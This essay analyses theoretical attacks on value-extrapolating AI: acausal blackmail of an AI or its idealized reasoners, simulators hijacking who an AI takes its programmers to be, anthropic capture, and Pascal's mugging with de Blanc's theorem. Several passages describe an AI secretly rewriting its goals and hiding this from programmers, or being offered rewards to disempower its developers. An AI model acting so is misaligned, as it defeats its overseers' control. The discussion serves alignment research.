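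According to *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post critical of the proposal, the definition starts with a mathematical model of one human brain. It then places the modelled person in a specified environment, where they spend centuries reflecting on what is good. Other discussions add that the person has very powerful computers, which they could use to enhance their own abilities or build AI systems inside the environment. The utility function U is whatever the person settles on at the end, and the real AI tries to make U as high as possible. Christiano, in *Indirect decision theory*, writes the general idea as U(w), meaning how good he would judge a possible world w to be after idealized reflection.

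The AI only has to reason about what the person would conclude, so nobody has to run those centuries of reflection. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the definition to "the number of primes less than 2^(2^100)", which specifies an exact number that would be very hard to compute. A better AI would presumably estimate the person's conclusions more accurately.

The person might use their computers to work out what was happening in the real world and then output a single number for the AI to try to raise, rather than a set of values. One early commenter worried that this would let the AI influence the person without causal contact. A person who predicted the AI in enough detail might end up choosing a definition that was easy for the AI to satisfy. Another commenter replied that the person should take no input from the AI and should not run it inside the environment, for the same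 reasons they should not run any other unsafe AI there. This reply seems sound, but it requires the person to avoid reasoning closely about the one agent that will act on their answer. Distant agents raise the same problem, and there may be many more of them.

### The argument of 2013

In 2013 a LessWrong contributor announced a new argument against Christiano's approach but would not state it, because basilisks were still a forbidden topic. The contributor called it X, reported that Christiano agreed it was serious, and estimated that anyone who understood both Christiano's idea and basilisks could work it out in about five minutes, since there was supposedly only one obvious way to combine the two. Most people who replied also only hinted at the argument, so what follows is a reconstruction.

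The AI's goal depends on what the person in the definition concludes. That person has centuries to think and enormous computing power, so they might predict distant superintelligences far better than anyone can today. A distant superintelligence that can also predict the person has a motive to influence the conclusion, because the conclusion determines what a powerful AI will do with everything it can reach. The superintelligence could commit to doing harm unless the conclusion favours its own goal. If the person discovers this commitment and gives in, the concession becomes part of U.

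The hints fit this reading fairly well. One commenter in the thread listed UDT, indirect normativity and Roko's basilisk as prerequisites. Yudkowsky accepted in his reply that blackmail could let a "remote attacker" take over an AI whose designers had not prepared it for this. Another participant at first thought the argument applied only if the people in the definition were not smart enough to follow something like UDT, then saw a more general version but considered it too speculative to be the biggest problem with Christiano's proposal.

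Yudkowsky was describing an attack on the AI, while the other participant was thinking of an attack on the people whose conclusions the AI follows. The same demand could succeed against either, with quite different results.

### If the AI concedes

Suppose the AI will eventually control resources worth 100 units if all of them go to what people value. A threatener demands a tenth of them for its own goal, which is worthless to people. Conceding would reduce that value by 10 units, and the threatened harm is 50, as in the earlier worked example. The idealized reasoners have never considered the threatener and correctly conclude that all the resources should go to what people value, but the AI models the threatener and gives in.

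If the AI simply hands over the tenth, its goal stays the same. It still counts this as a loss of 10, and it would stop if it became convinced that the threatener did not exist. Anyone who could compare its plans with the extrapolation's conclusions would see that a tenth was missing.

The threatener might demand that the AI change its goal, because an AI that gives in reluctantly will look for a way out. An AI that has rewritten its utility function to favour a 90/10 split will keep to that split willingly. It would have no reason to undo the change, since by its new standards the old goal would be the mistake. A commenter in 2013 raised another possibility, that an AI with the wrong decision theory loses its bargaining games and effectively abandons the extrapolation.

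Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* describes a more extreme demand. An AI models a paperclip maximizer, the stock example of a powerful AI with a worthless goal. It concludes that the maximizer will do something very bad unless the AI immediately rewrites its own utility function so that its goal is to fill the universe with paperclips, and hides the change from its programmers. An AI would normally protect its utility function, but this one has a reason to change it, because doing so would prevent something its current goals rate as very bad.

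This demand would make the AI give up all 100 units instead of a tenth of them, so a threatened harm of 50 would not be enough even if the AI were certain of it. If the AI gave the threat a probability of 1/5, the harm would have to be greater than 500. The entry does not specify the harm, but the scenario works only if it is very large or very likely. The secrecy matters too, because programmers who learned of the change in time might be able to reverse it.

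The entry adds that the scenario is not dangerous to the extent that the AI cannot model such a mind or cannot consider the decision theories that make the threat relevant. A sceptical commenter on the same page considers the related worry that a hostile superintelligence simulated inside the AI might break out. The commenter argues that an AI with that much computing power would already be thinking about how to think, so the important question is whether it can accurately judge its own robustness. The reply is that designers might build a powerful AI that deliberately uses only a fraction of its abilities, which could then contain something smaller but hostile and unrestrained.

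The sceptic's point about judging one's own robustness also applies to blackmail, since an AI that knew it was bad at bargaining might avoid modelling distant agents. But an AI that predicts the threatener correctly and keeps full control of the model, so that nothing breaks out, can still decide to give in.

### If the idealized reasoners concede

Now suppose the AI has an excellent decision theory and never thinks about the threatener, but the idealized reasoners do. They decide that losing a tenth is better than suffering the harm, so they settle on a utility function that gives its highest score to a world in which the threatener gets its tenth. The AI works out their conclusion accurately and acts on it.

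The AI would find no mistake to correct, because it judges every proposed change to itself by U, and giving up the tenth now scores higher under U than keeping it. When the AI alone concedes, the tenth is a loss it would rather avoid, but after the reasoners concede, giving up the tenth is part of what "good" means. Even proof that the threatener had never existed might not reverse this. The reasoners could make the concession conditional on the threatener's existence, but the threatener would have every reason to demand an unconditional one.

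An outside reviewer such as Yudkowsky's "Last Judge" might not catch the problem either, because someone who saw only the result might have trouble telling a concession to a threat from a discovery about what people value.

The damage could also be larger than the demand. Suppose that the reasoners carelessly express their concession as a weighted sum:

U = 0.9 × (what people value) + 0.1 × (the threatener's goal).

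If the threatener's goal is simple, it may take far fewer resources to satisfy than human values do. Suppose that one unit of resources yields either 1 unit of what people value or 20 units of the threatener's goal. Using it for people adds 0.9 to U, while using it for the threatener adds 2, so the AI gives the threatener everything. Reasoners with centuries to think would probably avoid this mistake. But *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* points out more generally that an AI maximizing a reasonable approximation of the right utility function could still produce a very different world from the one that maximizing the right function would produce.

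The reasoners do not have to concede for the threat to affect what happens. The AI can only estimate their conclusion, so it may have to act while unsure whether they gave in. Suppose that a concession would lead them to take 50 points off any world that left the demand unmet. The AI's options would then have these scores:

| What the AI does | Score if the reasoners refused | Score if the reasoners conceded |
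|---|---|---|
| Gives the threatener nothing | 100 | 50 |
| Gives the threatener a tenth | 90 | 100 |

If the AI assigns probability q to the reasoners having conceded, giving nothing has an expected score of 100 − 50q, and giving a tenth has an expected score of 90 + 10q. Giving a tenth is better when q is greater than 1/6, so an AI that was 80% sure the reasoners had refused would still give a tenth. It would be maximizing expected utility correctly, and its decision theory might make it perfectly resistant to threats aimed at the AI itself.

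Nor is it clear that the reasoners would be hard to threaten. People do not follow any one decision theory consistently, and they sometimes give in to ordinary blackmail and sometimes resist it. In the earlier example, the threatener came out ahead if the chance of a concession was better than 1/11, or about 9.1%. Suppose that the reasoners reconsider the threat once a century, each time with a 1% chance of giving in permanently. Over ten centuries the chance that they concede is

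1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%,

which is just enough. The 1% is invented, and reasoners who became wiser might become steadily harder to threaten. But a long deliberation helps only if they are better at correcting concessions than at making them. How long the deliberation should last is one of the choices that *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* criticizes Christiano's definition for leaving to its designers.

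Because CEV requires agreement, a few frightened people could not give away a tenth of the future, whereas one person could under Christiano's definition. But if the threat gives one well-informed person a good reason to concede, it may give nearly everyone the same reason. People who wanted to concede could also describe conceding as a way to prevent the threatened harm, and might then need only the lower level of agreement that CEV requires for preventing something.

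### Whether the replies answer the argument

Yudkowsky's main reply in 2013 was that the problem extends beyond indirect normativity to any AI that ends up with a logical decision theory, meaning one that takes account of logical connections between agents' choices as well as causal ones. UDT and functional decision theory (FDT) are examples. He added that AIs using CDT also have the problem when they meet agents that can make credible commitments. He thought the remedy was an equilibrium in which blackmail does not benefit the blackmailer, but nobody yet knew how to describe such an equilibrium.

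He is right about threats against the AI. If programmers gave an AI a fixed list of values, a threatener could still demand a tenth of its resources, and the AI would face the same choice between losing 10 and risking 50. Another commenter thought that a direct approach might avoid the problem. It would avoid only threats against the idealized reasoners, because a fixed list leaves no later deliberation for a threatener to influence. Indirect normativity therefore has both the weakness that Yudkowsky described and a second one, which a better decision theory for the AI would not remove.

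A different reply came from a commenter whose own variant of the proposal had a team of emulated researchers deliberate while an outside AI estimated their conclusions. The commenter argued that the researchers could notice any problem that people can notice now. They could refuse to bargain until they were ready, and avoid using tools they did not understand to do so, so only a problem that nobody could ever solve would be fatal. The commenter thought it more plausible that the outside AI would have the wrong decision theory and lose.

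This has merit, because the researchers would have far more time than anyone has had so far, and the people who set up the deliberation could warn them about threats at the start. But the threatener is trying to predict their final answer, and a refusal to bargain during the first few centuries does not determine that answer. Waiting gives the researchers the time they need if they would eventually work out how to refuse and then stick to it, but if they would eventually concede, the threatener only has to predict further ahead.

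They may also find it hard to know when they have started bargaining. They might study what kinds of civilization exist for ordinary scientific reasons, and come across the threatener's commitment before deciding how to treat such commitments. To be safe, they would need to recognize dangerous lines of thought in advance, using only the understanding they had at the start. Someone objected early on that a village fool could not carry out Christiano's deliberation, and asked how anyone could be confident that a reasonably intelligent human could. Outwitting a superintelligence might take much more ability than thinking clearly about ethics.

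The commenter's reply makes failure less likely if the researchers start out cautious and improve as they go. It also relies on a general strategy of leaving every difficulty to wiser versions of ourselves. That strategy works when they can solve a problem before it affects them. It may not work for threats, because becoming wiser could itself expose them to the threat.

Christiano later moved away from relying on hypothetical people in strange circumstances, partly because they might reach bad conclusions. In a newer formulation, the AI would define utility through the judgements of people who live in the real world under its protection. Ideally, none of them could tell from their situation that they were choosing the utility function. That would make them harder to threaten, because people who don't know that their answer will direct a powerful AI have no obvious way to bargain with it.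 But Christiano doubted that the strong form of this could work. People might become wiser, realize that something in their past had gone wrong, and keep quiet because reporting it would mean that their own world never came about. Conceding to a threat early on would be a mistake in deliberation, and Christiano thought that early mistakes of that kind would be a problem for basically any approach.

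## How simulators could change what the AI believes about its situation

Christiano's newer formulation relies on the judgement of people in the real world, so the AI has to work out who those people are. The AI receives keystrokes, camera images and files, and infers that people with certain minds produced them. Anyone who could change that inference could change whose wishes the AI follows, without threatening it.

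*Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* (Arbital, last updated by Yudkowsky and others in 2016) explains how a superintelligence too far away to send a signal to Earth might still change what an AI here believes about its situation. The example is an AI designed to do what its programmers mean. This AI identifies the programmers as the cause of the keystrokes it receives, models them, and tries to do what they really want. The distant superintelligence runs many copies of the AI, or of AIs so similar that the original cannot tell itself apart from them, and gives them the same keystrokes.

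The AI on Earth predicts that powerful agents elsewhere are running simulated copies of it. It can't rule out being one of these copies, so it concludes that a simulator is the most likely cause of the keystrokes it receives. It then takes "the programmers" to be whatever the simulator has placed at the keyboard. If the simulator has made them want paperclips, the AI will sincerely try to make paperclips. Arbital calls this "probable environment hacking".

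Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) seems vulnerable in the same way, because the AI has to find humanity in its model of the world. A simulator could match everything the AI has observed, including every book and conversation in its records. It could change only what those observations leave open, such as the conclusions people would reach after centuries of reflection, which the AI has to estimate.

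The superintelligence has no direct effect on Earth, so all the harm comes from what the AI believes about it. If the superintelligence uses a logical decision theory, it has a reason to run the copies, because it may treat its own choice as linked to the AI's prediction of that choice. The superintelligence would prefer, though, that the AI believed in copies that were never run.

### Counting the copies

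Suppose the AI is sure that a simulator is running N copies, and gives equal weight to being each copy and to being the original. There are N + 1 possibilities and N of them are copies, so the probability that it is a copy is

N / (N + 1).

One copy makes this 50%, nine copies make it 90%, and 99,999 copies make it 99.999%.

The simulator stands to gain the original AI's whole future light cone, meaning everything that AI could ever reach or affect. Suppose that running one copy takes 1 unit of resources and that steering the original is worth a trillion units. The 99,999 copies then take less than a ten-millionth of what the simulator could gain, so the scheme is worth trying if its chance of working is better than one in ten million. These numbers are invented, but Yudkowsky expects the real simulations to take very few resources too, since the simulator only has to run the AI as it was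 before it became superintelligent.

The AI cannot be sure that the simulator exists, and what follows from its uncertainty depends on how it counts. Let r be the probability of a simulator that runs N copies. One method is to fix the probability of each possible world first and then divide it among the observers in that world. If r is 1/1,000, the AI's probability of being a copy can then never exceed 1/1,000, whatever N is. Another method gives more weight to worlds that contain more copies of the AI, which makes the probability

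rN / (rN + 1).

With r still at 1/1,000 and a million copies, this comes to 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. A simulator that almost certainly does not exist would dominate the AI's beliefs only because the hypothesis includes so many copies. Philosophers have not settled which method is right, so the designers would have to choose one or let the AI choose.

Any rule that counts agents gives them a reason to copy themselves. Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, noted this problem in a different proposal, in which an AI would follow the combined instructions of alien AIs. He wrote that the proposal might need a filter to pick out aliens that had arisen independently, because otherwise aliens could increase their influence by spawning copies. An extrapolating AI might similarly try to ignore copies that somebody had made in order to be counted, but it would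 have to do so without knowing whether it was one of them.

Rival simulators would also not cancel out as opposite threats might. If one runs 60,000 copies and its opponent runs 40,000, the original is still one of 100,001, and the wishes of real people get almost no weight. The rivals might even share an interest. *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), a post by David Matolcsi, suggests that all possible simulators would like a civilization to hand power to an AI that works out what simulators on the whole want and then provides it.

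*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* describes a separate worry, that a prior favouring simple programs would itself give weight to simulators, because some simple programs generate universes whose inhabitants want to influence anyone using that prior.

### What the attack requires

Yudkowsky's entry lists three conditions under which the attack should work by default. The AI must reason about the causes of its own sense data, as an agent that understands it is part of the world would. It must think that distant superintelligences probably use logical decision theories and care what happens in our future light cone. Finally, its goal must change when its beliefs about its environment change.

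An extrapolating AI would probably meet the first and last of these conditions. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory of reasoning for agents inside the world they model, and a procedure for working out what humanity wants has to refer to humanity somehow. The condition about distant superintelligences is much more speculative. An agent that cared only about its own region would have no use for our future, and nobody knows what proportion of powerful agents would care about regions they can never visit. But what matters here is the AI's belief about these conditions, which could be wrong.

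Arbital lists this danger separately from blackmail, where an AI that gives in knows what people want and sacrifices some of it to avoid something worse. If the AI instead mistakes characters controlled by the simulator for its programmers, it makes no concession and doesn't notice that anything has been lost. A policy of refusing threats would not help, because nobody has made a demand.

The result looks more like the case in which the idealized reasoners concede, since the AI again finds nothing to correct. But here the AI is extrapolating somebody else, while real people have not changed their minds and would not, however long they reflected. If the AI became convinced that it was on Earth, it would go back to serving its actual programmers, unless it had already rewritten itself.

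An AI might be hard to convince that it is not in a simulation, though. In Matolcsi's post, people ask an honest superintelligent oracle to predict whether, ten years later, their president will approve of having gone to war with an alien civilization or of having given in to its territorial demands. By any ordinary calculation, they should fight. But the oracle decides that it is probably in a short simulation that takes little computation and contains only itself and its observations. It also decides that most simulators have values closer to the aliens' and will therefore show it an approving president only if it recommends giving in. It recommends giving in, and the aliens take over a planet. A farmer who lives there asks why anyone would simulate a poor farmer's life in such detail just to influence an oracle. The oracle agrees that this would be a good argument if his life were simulated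 in detail, but thinks the simulation probably includes only the one sentence it heard from him.

The farmer has evidence that the oracle lacks, because he knows that he exists. An extrapolating AI might similarly dismiss its programmers' objections because it lacks their evidence that they exist, and the better it was at imagining simulators, the less weight it would give those objections.

### Whether the belief would be a mistake

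The Arbital entry credits Christiano with noticing the attack. In the comments he declined the credit, saying that the attack had been clear to others before him and that he would rather researchers focused on less exotic failures for now. He also argued that an AI that fell for the attack would have failed at learning.

Christiano distinguished a mild form of the problem from a severe one. In the mild form, the AI makes a few errors because it thinks it may be in a simulation, and people correct them. They can do this with a signal that the AI has to obey as a raw input, whoever it believes sent it. The distant superintelligence cannot control that signal, because people on Earth send it. The damage is then limited, as long as a few errors cannot cause a catastrophe. Christiano called this requirement "still a very hard constraint", since the same error could occur in all of the AI's prediction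 systems at once and persist until someone stepped in. He thought that safe designs would face a similar constraint for more ordinary reasons.

In the severe form, the AI is 99.999% sure that it is in a simulation and might make tens of thousands of errors. Christiano agreed that this would be dire, but he hoped that an AI that had wrongly predicted a simulator's intervention a hundred times would have learned to stop predicting it.

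Christiano blamed the severe form on giving equal weight to every observer, which he called a critical learning failure. He contrasted this with AIXI, a theoretical agent built on Solomonoff's reasoner. AIXI has to compete with every computable way of predicting its observations, including some simple ones that reject the simulation argument. One could debate whether AIXI would assign a probability of 50% or 99.999% to being in a simulation, but Christiano thought the figure would certainly not have more than twenty nines after the decimal point. He expected the same of existing techniques.

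Suppose that predictors that reject the simulation argument start with a combined weight of 1/1,000. The odds in favour of a simulation are then 999 to 1, however many copies the simulator runs. Suppose also that the predictors that accept the argument give an ordinary, uneventful result only a 10% chance, while the others give it a chance of nearly 100%. Each uneventful result then divides the odds by about ten, so three of them bring the odds to about even. An AI that counts observers might remain confident that it is in a simulation after any number of uneventful results. The simulator can run more copies that already remember those results, and the AI would have to count those copies too.

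Yudkowsky replied by asking whether the belief was really an error. If the attack works only on an AI that correctly predicts millions of simulations, he would expect distant superintelligences to run millions of simulations. Bluffing would take fewer resources, but if the AI understood the superintelligences well enough to see through a bluff, they would have to actually run the simulations. A safeguard that removes false beliefs could then fail, because the simulator would have made the belief true. Yudkowsky wanted a solution that would work even if a million indistinguishable copies really existed.

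He seems right that accuracy is not enough. But Christiano also said that calling such beliefs "true" or "false" assumes too much philosophy, and his standard does not require settling that question. The AI's makers care about what the original does on Earth, where a predictor that ignores simulators will continue to be right. They therefore have reason to prefer it even if it would mislead all million copies. But they have no demonstration that a highly capable AI would keep using such a predictor after thinking the matter through.

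Matolcsi thinks the biggest mistake was to ask the oracle for probabilities at all, since a decision usually matters far more in reality than in a simulation that takes little compute. Suppose the AI gives 99.999% to being a copy, whose choices affect 1 unit of value, and 0.001% to being the original, whose choices affect a billion. Weighted by probability, the stakes are about 1 unit if it is a copy and 0.00001 × 1,000,000,000 = 10,000 units if it is the original. The AI should therefore act almost entirely as if it were the original on Earth, while still believing that it is probably a copy.

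This would protect an extrapolating AI only if its goal let it weigh one set of people against another. An AI that first decides who its programmers most probably are, and then serves them, would never make that comparison. The simulator can also change the comparison by offering the copies something outside the simulation, which makes their choices matter more.

### Adding rewards and punishments

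Once a simulator rewards or punishes its copies of the AI, its influence no longer depends on what "the programmers" refers to, because the AI can keep its own goal and still expect to do better by giving in. In the earlier example, an AI using causal decision theory (CDT) conceded if it assigned a probability above 1/5 to being the threatener's model. If the AI is sure that the threatener exists, a single copy raises that probability to 1/2. If the threatener has only a 1/1,000 chance of existing, an AI that favours worlds with more copies will still concede if the threatener would run more than 250 of them. This way of counting removes the main reassurance about acausal threats, which was that no particular threatener was likely enough to matter.

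Rolf Nelson suggested in 2007 that people could use the same combination against a hostile AI. They would publicly promise that if they ever had a friendly superintelligence, they would ask it to run copies of the hostile AI that might have arisen instead, with the same beliefs and observations. The friendly AI would switch off any copy that tried to destroy humanity before it could achieve its goal, but would allow a copy that changed its ways to finish. A hostile AI that had read the promise could not be sure that it was the original. In December 2007 Nelson noted that the philosopher Adam Elga had described a similar situation in 2004, in which a villain, Dr. Evil, must consider that he may be a copy who will be tortured if he does not surrender. Elga concluded that a rational Dr. Evil should let this deter him, but was "not entirely comfortable" with that conclusion.

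In November 2007 Nelson also proposed a more open promise, under which a future AI would choose the most useful commitment people could have made, and they would keep it. Keeping it would use no more than about a hundred-thousandth of their resources, and CEV would be the standard for whether it had been worth making. He thought the chance of deterring a hostile AI was small but not negligible. Bostrom briefly discussed the idea in *Superintelligence* under the name "anthropic capture", as a way to control an AI that thinks it may be in a simulation and behaves in ways it expects the simulators to reward.

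In *Things that could go wrong* (2007) and *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), Nelson listed reasons why the deterrence might fail. The hostile AI's makers might have programmed it to assume that its world is real, or it might have a policy of ignoring all attempts to manipulate it. It might run many copies of itself, or use more and more computing power to see whether a simulator could keep up. Other simulation hypotheses might outweigh the one that people wanted it to consider. Nelson also observed that humans never change their behaviour because of simulation arguments, and that the reasons for this might apply to other powerful minds. Most of these obstacles to restraining a hostile AI would help protect an extrapolating one.

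Matolcsi developed the most detailed version in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). If humanity succeeds in building an aligned superintelligence and spreads through the universe, it could simulate many societies on the verge of building AI. The simulators would watch any unaligned AI that took over one of these simulations. If it left people alive and free on Earth, and changed its own code so that it always would, the simulators would give it ten planets in the real universe. It would have to make the change before it became intelligent enough to find out whether it was in a simulation. An AI that refused would get at most a server to run on.

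For an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, sparing humanity costs one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it is in such a simulation. If the probability of the simulation is s, the offer is worth accepting when

10s > 1 − s,

or when s is greater than 1/11. Matolcsi does not regard this as a threat, because even an AI that refuses ends up no worse off than if nobody had simulated it.

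Matolcsi had written the post partly in reply to Nate Soares of MIRI, who doubted that the successful civilizations would have enough resources to rescue the others. Soares considered the branches of a quantum multiverse that start from our present position. If success requires 75 even-odds coincidences, it happens in about one branch in 2⁷⁵, or 4 × 10²², and the survivors could barely obtain a single star for everyone else even by trading away all their matter. Matolcsi thought this far too pessimistic, and added that the simulators need not have branched off recently, since any civilization roughly like ours might have the same idea. The reply in the comments was that civilizations that branched off earlier would have many more doomed relatives to rescue.

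Soares also expected the survivors to find better uses for their resources. Matolcsi's answer was to commit himself in advance, but several commenters doubted that he could. One compared it to a child's promise to spend all his adult money on comic books, which the adult would ignore. Matolcsi thought an adult might well honour a childhood promise that cost only a hundred-millionth of his wealth.

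Another commenter pointed out that the unaligned AI could also use simulations. After winning, it could simulate young AIs, rewarding those that ignore humanity, and if it had been very likely to win, it could run far more simulations than people could. Matolcsi replied that the rewards would use most of the resources, and that people would give up more than one planet to save Earth, whereas a paperclip maximizer would not. But the AI might lose much more than a planet by delaying its expansion. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year's delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach. Since that is only about one part in five billion of the reachable universe, he thinks people could still compensate the AI for it.

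The objection most relevant to value extrapolation is that the number of simulations doesn't matter. To an AI that maximizes expected utility, a million simulations that offer ten planets each are worth the same as one that offers ten million. Matolcsi largely accepted this. He kept the large number because the first AI to take over might reason less carefully and be swayed by thinking it was probably in a simulation. He also conceded that such an AI could later fall for worse offers from other simulators. People who hope that an unaligned AI will spare them are therefore hoping it has a weakness that the designers of an extrapolating AI would need to remove.

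A more immediate influence could come from parties that can tell the AI directly what they are offering, unlike a distant superintelligence beyond the reach of any signal. In a February 2026 post, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, discusses who besides their developers might offer rewards to AI systems that seek them. A hostile country, or an AI that had already taken over, could claim that it will later reward or simulate an AI depending on whether that AI helped disempower its developers. Redwood considers it worryingly likely that such offers would influence reward-seeking systems, and finds the available countermeasures somewhat unreliable.

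The AI would weigh any such offer against every other payoff it can imagine. Michael Vassar, commenting on Nelson's 2007 list, pointed out that an AI might see a small chance of an infinite payoff available only if its world was real, and would then act as if it were real. It might equally see a small chance of such a payoff available only in some unlikely kind of simulation, and act as if it were in that simulation.

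## How tiny probabilities of huge payoffs can take over the calculation

Building an AI for which nothing is infinitely valuable would rule out the infinite payoffs in Vassar's example, but it would not solve the problem. As Yudkowsky (2007) explained in *Pascal's Mugging*, very large finite payoffs can control an expected-utility calculation in much the same way. In his story, a stranger demands five dollars. He says that our world is a computer simulation and that, unless he gets the money, he will use magic powers from outside it to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people.

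The arrows are a compact way to write enormous numbers. 3↑↑3 means 3 to the power of 3³, which is 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes in it, and the mugger's number has one more arrow. The known universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, too few to write out even 3↑↑↑3 in ordinary digits, but a short computer program can define it.

Most people would laugh and walk on. Yudkowsky would have refused too, but he couldn't say what rule he was following. An AI that calculated every probability and multiplied it by the stakes would need such a rule built in, because it would have no separate common sense to overrule the answer.

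Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, retold the story with smaller numbers. His mugger has forgotten to bring a gun, so he offers Pascal a deal. Pascal first replies sensibly that the more the mugger promises to pay back, the less likely he is to pay. The mugger then claims to have magic powers, and asks how likely it is that he has them and will keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. Once he has committed himself to that figure, the mugger can choose the payoff. He offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for a wallet worth one happy day to Pascal, so the expected gain is

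1,000 quadrillion / 10 quadrillion − 1 = 99 days.

Pascal hands over the wallet.

Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven outweighs any finite sacrifice. The usual reply is that there are many possible gods, including one who admits only atheists to heaven. The infinite payoffs on each side are the same size, so it is easy to argue that they cancel. Pascal's mugging involves only finite quantities and ordinary arithmetic, so someone who rejects infinite values still needs a reply to it.

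### Payoffs that grow faster than probabilities shrink

A prior that favours simple hypotheses does not necessarily stop a mugger's huge promised payoffs from dominating expected utility. Such a prior halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit needed to describe it, so an n-bit hypothesis has probability 2⁻ⁿ. Suppose that for each n there is an n-bit hypothesis on which a given action gains 2²ⁿ units of utility. That hypothesis contributes 2⁻ⁿ × 2²ⁿ = 2ⁿ to the action's expected utility, so the less probable hypotheses contribute more.

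| Length in bits | Probability | Payoff | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | about 1 million | 1,024 |
| 20 | about 1 in a million | about 1.1 trillion | about 1 million |
| 30 | about 1 in a billion | about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | about 1.1 billion |

If the action's ordinary effects, as far as the AI knows, add up to a few hundred units, the 10-bit hypothesis already outweighs them. The 20-bit hypothesis counts a thousand times as much as the 10-bit one, and the pattern continues without end, so less likely hypotheses have more influence on the calculation.

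Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) shows roughly how large a payoff has to be before a simplicity prior fails. A mugger who offers to save a googol lives (10¹⁰⁰) isn't a serious problem. A full description of his claim would have to include the laws of his universe and his reasons for making the offer. If that takes more than 332 bits, its probability is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and the offer is worth less than one life. But if he offers a googolplex lives, or 10 to the power of a googol, the description would need more than a googol bits to make the offer worth less than one life. It is hard to believe that changing the number makes the story that much more complicated.

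For this reason Yudkowsky thought Bostrom's numbers were too small to illustrate the problem. He was willing to give a random stranger's claim to such powers a probability below 1 in 10¹⁸, which is low enough to justify refusing an offer of 1,000 quadrillion happy days. He also regretted that people had begun to use "Pascal's mugging" for any charitable appeal with high stakes, whatever its probability of success.

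One could penalise hypotheses that need a lot of computation, as the mugger's story does. Yudkowsky considered this in 2007 and called it a hack. The penalty would also favour the idea that distant galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, because a backdrop takes less memory to simulate.

### De Blanc's theorem

Peter de Blanc, one of the people with whom Yudkowsky had discussed the problem in 2006, turned it into a theorem. The agent in de Blanc (2009), *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, acts and receives perceptions forever, and its utility depends on the whole sequence of perceptions. The proof assumes the following:

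- The agent gives a probability above zero to every environment that a computer program could generate.
- There is a computable floor under these probabilities. Given a program's number in a list of all programs, one can calculate a positive number that the probability of its environment never falls below.
- Utility is unbounded, and a program can find high values of it. For any number m, it can find a finite run of perceptions after which utility is sure to be at least m.

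The proof begins by defining B(n) as the largest number that any of the first n programs prints before stopping. For any computable function f, B(n) is greater than f(n) for infinitely many n.

De Blanc then turns each of these programs into an environment. The environment first repeats everything the agent has seen so far. It then runs the program to get a number, finds a run of perceptions worth at least that much, and shows it to the agent. This construction is mechanical, so the floor under the environment's probability is computable, and so is 1 divided by the floor. B must exceed that quantity infinitely often. For infinitely many environments, then, the payoff is larger than 1 divided by the probability, and

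probability × utility ≥ 1.

A sum that contains infinitely many such terms never settles on a finite value.

More evidence doesn't help, since each of these environments predicts everything the agent has already seen. Changing policy doesn't help either, because the environments produce the same perceptions whatever the agent does. If utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is therefore either infinite or undefined. If utility has no lower limit, the expected utility of every policy is either minus infinity or undefined. If utility has neither limit, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

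This is much worse than paying one mugger. An AI that pays a mugger loses five dollars and can still choose sensibly between its other options. De Blanc's agent has no way to say whether curing a disease is better than starting a war, and no mugger has to appear for this to happen. A real AI would have to stop adding somewhere, and its decision could depend on where it stopped. Suppose it is comparing actions A and B. Hypotheses with an even number of bits favour A by 2²ⁿ, and those with an odd number favour B by the same amount. After one to six bits, the total in favour of A is

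−2, +2, −6, +10, −22, +42.

The AI's preference reverses every time it considers a slightly more complicated hypothesis, so giving it more computing power doesn't make its choice more reliable.

De Blanc thought his most questionable assumption might be that utility depends only on perceptions, which is like caring about how your family appears to you but not about the family itself. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, an unfinished note, argues for a similar result without that assumption. Its example is a program that contains everything the agent has observed and then simulates one long, happy life m↑↑↑m times. A larger m adds only about log m bits to the program, so the probability falls in proportion to 1/m while the value grows as m↑↑↑m. The note assumes that each additional identical happy life adds the same value, however many there already are.

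Unbounded utility does not always cause trouble. A critic of the theorem gave the example of an agent that tosses a fair coin and gets one unit of utility for each head before the first tail. There is no limit to what it might get, but its expected utility is

1/4 × 1 + 1/8 × 2 + 1/16 × 3 + … = 1.

The problem comes from combining an unbounded utility function with a prior that gives every computable environment a nonzero probability. The critic proposed requiring a utility function whose expected value under the prior is finite. This solves the problem by definition, but an extrapolating AI is supposed to get its utility function from people, whose values may not meet that requirement.

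*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI from maximizing rewards to maximizing a much wider class of utility functions. Its proof that an optimal policy exists requires the utility function to be continuous, meaning that two histories have nearly the same utility if they agree for long enough. Because the agent has finitely many possible actions and perceptions at each step, every continuous utility function is bounded, so de Blanc's problem cannot arise.

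Wyeth and Hutter also show that a bound alone doesn't guarantee that an optimal policy exists. In their example, an agent can collect a single reward, worth 1 − 1/t at step t. Waiting one more step always raises the reward, such as from 0.9 at step 10 to about 0.909 at step 11, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. Their agent is well defined for the utility functions they allow, but human values may not have that form.

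### Two places where this could enter an extrapolation

The first is the AI's beliefs about the world. Suppose the idealized reasoners conclude that every happy life adds the same amount of value, without limit, and the AI reports this correctly. It can either protect 8 billion people for certain or sacrifice them to test a 40-bit hypothesis, which has a probability of about one in a trillion. If the hypothesis is true, the test would create 2⁸⁰ happy lives. The expected number of lives created is therefore 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, so the AI sacrifices everyone even though its extrapolation and arithmetic are both correct.

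Such a hypothesis doesn't have to involve magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. The stranger's argument relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and on the tiny chance that an everyday action affects it. An AI would face similar considerations in almost every decision.

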